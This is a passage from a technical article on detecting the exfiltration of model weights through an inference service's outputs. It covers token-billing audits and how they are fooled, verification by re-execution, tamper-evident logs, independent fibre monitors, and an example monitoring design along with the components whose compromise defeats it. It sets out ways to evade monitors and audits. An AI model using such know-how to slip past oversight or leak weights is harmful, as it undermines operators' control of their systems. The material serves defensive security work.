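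If the example host's operator allowed 254 bytes for each reported token, an 11.2% exaggeration would make room for almost 25 GB of weights a day, and a 0.28% exaggeration for about 600 MB. The researchers propose charging by the character, because the character count doesn't depend on how the company splits the text. Likewise, an operator doesn't need the host's tokenization for a byte balance if they measure the length of the delivered text and count the pieces at the gateway.

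A statistical audit can also catch this kind of exaggeration. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit in which a trusted auditor has access to the model's token probabilities. For each reply, the auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the reported number. A running score grows when the reported counts are consistently too high. In tests, the auditor detected false reporting after fewer than about 70 replies, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest company below 5%.

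*Token Inflation* then showed how to get past an audit of this type. A company could over-report on some replies and under-report on others, raising its total by 50.85% while staying below the threshold.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the customer never sees the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed a way to check it without revealing it:

1. The company turns each reasoning token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
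2. It combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs again, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any entry changes the final hash.
3. It gives the final hash to a trusted auditor, who later asks for a random sample of entries and checks that they fit.
4. The auditor's software scores whether the sampled tokens suit the reasoning around them and whether that reasoning suits the answer.

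The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in the researchers' tests. *Token Inflation* showed that a company could defeat it by filling the tree with copies of its own genuine reasoning, which inflated the count by 1,469% on average without detection. Rejecting exact duplicates barely helped, because adding a few stray tokens to each copy gave it a new hash. The inflation from one version of the attack fell only from 550% to 537%.

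PALACE, the auditing method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. Here too, the company controls some of the evidence. *Token Inflation* found that adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised the estimate by 82 tokens on average. When the auditor also trusted training data from the company, the estimate rose by up to 247%.

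In the last method, the count is correct, but the company secretly makes the model write longer answers, for example by adding a hidden instruction to each prompt. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe five ways to do this. All five made answers more than ten times as long on average, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. To detect the practice, they ask each question twice, once with an added request for more detail, because a model already pushed to write at length expands its answer much less. The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. That doesn't prove dishonesty, since their definition of the practice includes any undisclosed instruction that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them.

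An attacker could use the same trick to generate more text in which to hide weights, and the tokens, text and bill would all match. The example host could write at most 1.6 times as much as it does now, so a 5% margin would leave room for about 18 GB a day instead of 11 GB. Re-execution should expose the trick, because the trusted copy would run the logged prompt without the hidden instruction and predict different tokens.

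A bill is therefore weak evidence for the byte balance. It usually repeats the host's count, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the count is right. But if a reply's billed tokens, excluding any reasoning tokens, far exceed the gateway's recount, someone should investigate the host, though there may be a commercial explanation. Chen and colleagues cite audits of commercial gateways that found bills off by as much as 62.8%.

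Unlike these customers, an operator owns the machines and can put its own counters around them. *Token Inflation* recommends evidence that the audited party doesn't control, such as hardware that attests to the software it is running, cryptographic proofs of the calculation, or re-execution by a third party. Cryptographic proofs would be the strongest evidence, but Rinberg and colleagues report that producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size.

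They also reject a less demanding alternative, in which the host sends fingerprints of its intermediate calculations for a checker to compare. An attacker could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and send correct fingerprints, even though the model hadn't generated the text.

### The log, the pairing rule and the checker

Re-execution has its own requirements, which Rinberg and colleagues set out in an appendix on trust. Two of them, unpredictable sampling and trusted random seeds, were described earlier with the verification scheme. The others concern the log, the pairing of messages and the machine that does the checking.

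The log must contain every message that leaves, exactly as it left. An attacker could keep some replies out of the log, or log the reply that the model would have written while sending something else. In the second case, the checker would re-run the logged reply, find it genuine and approve it. The host therefore must not write the log. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the gateway writes it, since it receives the actual reply and decides whether to pass it on.

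Nobody should be able to change a log entry after it is written. The appendix suggests keeping the log as a Merkle tree, signed with a key that only the logging device holds. Other systems would save the hashes they encounter and periodically check that the log still contains them, so an attacker would have to alter many machines at once to rewrite an entry. A second tree would record the approved versions of the model. Otherwise, an attacker might replace the reference copy with one that would let the altered replies pass.

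CoIn's failure showed that a Merkle tree can prove only that a record hasn't changed since someone made it, not that the record was true. So signatures and hashes don't help if the host writes the entries.

The pairing rule is the "one-in-one-out" rule mentioned earlier. The gateway can enforce it because it forwards each request, opens one slot for the response and closes the slot when the response ends. The rule forces an attacker to have someone outside request the data. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining it with identity checks on customers, so each theft leaves an account to investigate. Because the rule limits only the number of responses, the gateway can also set a maximum length for each one, based on the token limit in the request.

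The checker has to run its code correctly even when an attacker has taken over similar machines nearby. It handles only a sample, so it can run more slowly in exchange for better security. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on isolated hardware or ordinary processors, keeping the program simple, and monitoring every change to it. Separate teams could operate several checkers. If an attacker may already have altered the company's current software, the operator can use a version from before the break-in as the reference.

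A checker also holds a full copy of the weights, so it could leak them itself. It only needs to send its decisions, so the appendix proposes blocking all its other output. If each decision is one bit, a sample of 12,460 replies produces less than 1.6 KB of output.

### Several monitors on one fibre

Greenblatt's Redwood Research proposal deals with untrustworthy equipment by duplicating it. Optical splitters would feed monitors that have nothing in common. Some could come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case the standard chips contain a back door. They could also stay off the internet and show their totals on an attached screen, which staff would read in person.

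These monitors all measure the same thing, so one trustworthy monitor is enough to reveal extra traffic, as long as any one of them can raise the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues instead require the log, the sampling and the checker all to be trustworthy, because they do different jobs in sequence and a failure at any stage can let altered replies through. Using several checkers protects against a compromised one, but not against a false log that they all read.

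Byte counts are easier to duplicate than token counts because a monitor on a fibre can count bytes without a model, a tokenizer or customer data. But the monitor can't distinguish a genuine reply from stolen weights of the same length, so it can replace only the byte count in the comparison.

The monitors must be independent in practice too. If one administrator account can change the settings on all of them, an attacker needs only that account. Greenblatt also noted that one uncompromised monitor may not be enough against side channels. Preventing them might require securing the computers that operate the cable.

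### One complete arrangement

The following design combines these parts as an illustration, since no operator appears to have published one like it. The hosts use the leaner format, sending the gateway only four-byte token numbers. A different administrator account controls each component.

| Component | What it sees | What happens if the attacker controls it as well as the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Two meters on a split fibre from each host | The size and destination of every packet, but no content | The other meter still shows the surplus, if only one is compromised |
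| Gateway | Every prompt and reply in readable form | The comparison fails |
| Log store | Every prompt, reply and seed, signed by the gateway | Changed entries no longer match hashes saved elsewhere |
| Two machines that calculate the balance | Totals from the meters and reply lengths from the log | The other still raises the alarm, if only one is compromised |
| Verification server | A random sample of the log, and its own copy of the weights | Weights hidden in the wording go unnoticed, but the byte balance still works |
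| Egress limiter on the line out of the building | Total bytes | The fallback limit is gone, but the other checks still work |

A reply passes through the design in this order:

1. The gateway records the customer's request, attaches a seed from a trusted source and forwards both to a host.
2. The host returns token numbers. The two meters count the packets on the way.
3. The gateway checks that the response answers an open request, rejects numbers outside the vocabulary, and signs a log entry before releasing the text.
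4. Each balancing machine works out the expected bytes from the log and compares them with both meters. It alerts staff directly if they disagree, or if a meter or the log stops reporting.
5. The verification server re-runs its sample and sends out only its decisions.

The gateway is the only component whose compromise would defeat the comparison. It supplies the token count, matches responses to requests and writes the log, so an attacker who controlled both the gateway and the hosts could invent requests from customers who don't exist. For each request, the host would generate a genuine reply for the log but send the same number of bytes of weights over the fibre. The meters would record the expected number of bytes, and the verification server would approve the logged reply.

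Hardware speed would still limit this theft. A host that emits 10,000 tokens a second and can generate 16,000 has capacity for another 6,000, or about 2.1 GB a day at four bytes each. A thousand such hosts could send a 1 TB model to the gateway in about 12 hours, or a copy compressed sixteenfold in about 45 minutes. After that, only the egress limiter would slow the weights leaving the building.

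The gateway is also one of the most exposed machines in the design, because it accepts connections from the internet and has to process whatever customers send. The operator can reduce the risk by having an outer gateway deal with customers while a small relay behind it matches requests, writes the log and releases replies. Customers couldn't connect to the relay, and its program could be short enough for engineers to inspect in full.

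The outer gateway could then keep its own hash of every reply it receives, and the balancing machines could compare these hashes with the relay's log. If the relay logged one reply and forwarded another, the hashes wouldn't match. An attacker who controlled the hosts would have to take over both the relay and the outer gateway to hide the substitution.
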